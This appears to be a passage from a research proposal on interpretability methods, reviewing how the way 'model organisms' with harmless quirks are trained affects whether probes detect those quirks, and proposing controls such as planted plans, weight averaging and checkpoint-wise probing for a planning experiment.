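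The traces seem to come from overfitting to very uniform data, and mixing in pretraining text mostly removed them. But mixing sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well, and it doesn't reliably fix other problems with artificial test models.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can study it or test methods on it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how researchers make the model organism. They used seven training methods to build 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with a harmless quirk such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with four methods for interpreting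 activations.

How easily they found it still varied widely with the training method. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and sometimes between base models. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the success of one interpretability method in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. New models that learned a quirk by imitating the first models' outputs were harder to interpret, with average success falling from 41.1% to 16.3%.

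This is a serious problem for comparing the five arms. If probes found clearer plans after imitation than after outcome reward, imitation might have produced more planning, or it might only have stored the plans in a more readable form. Researchers can compare checkpoints with similar solve rates, but the quirk results show that equal behaviour doesn't guarantee equal readability. They should also train several versions of each arm, for example with two reinforcement algorithms or two sources of solutions, and trust only differences that persist across versions. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test outcome reinforcement, so the size of the problem for that method is unknown. In one family of quirks, changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the choice of method matters more than chance variation in data order.

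Damage to the model's other abilities may explain some of the variation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the quirk models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A simple readout of a model's activations revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Poor training can therefore hide a behaviour as well as make it artificially obvious. Every arm of the Sokoban experiment should include tests of general knowledge and ordinary conversation.

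Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data arbitrarily. They suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones instead:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

Setting q to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Lowering q can restore general abilities but lose some of the trained behaviour. For the bridging experiment, averaging would work better as an additional check than as the main method, because training never produced the averaged model.

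### Null results from weak probes

If the probes find no plan, the model may not have one, or it may store the plan in a form the probes can't detect. Before interpreting a null result, researchers should run the whole procedure on the Sokoban network, where Taufeeque and colleagues have already located the plan. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because that plan is unusually easy to find.

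A second control could be a language model with a planted plan. Researchers would add a training objective that makes one layer represent both routes and lets the stronger one determine the move. They could then weaken the planted signal until the probes missed it, to estimate roughly the weakest signal the probes can detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* gives a reason to plant the plan in several ways, since any single version might be much easier to detect than a plan the model learned on its own.

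Researchers should also save checkpoints throughout each training run, because a probe applied only to the final one could miss a mechanism that appeared earlier and then disappeared. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that imitation steadily adds specialised attention heads, while reinforcement activates relatively few and later drops some of them. (The paper's term for this, "dynamic search mode", describes the training process, not planning by the model.) Researchers should train new probes on each checkpoint, since an earlier probe may fail simply because the model has started to store the same plan differently.
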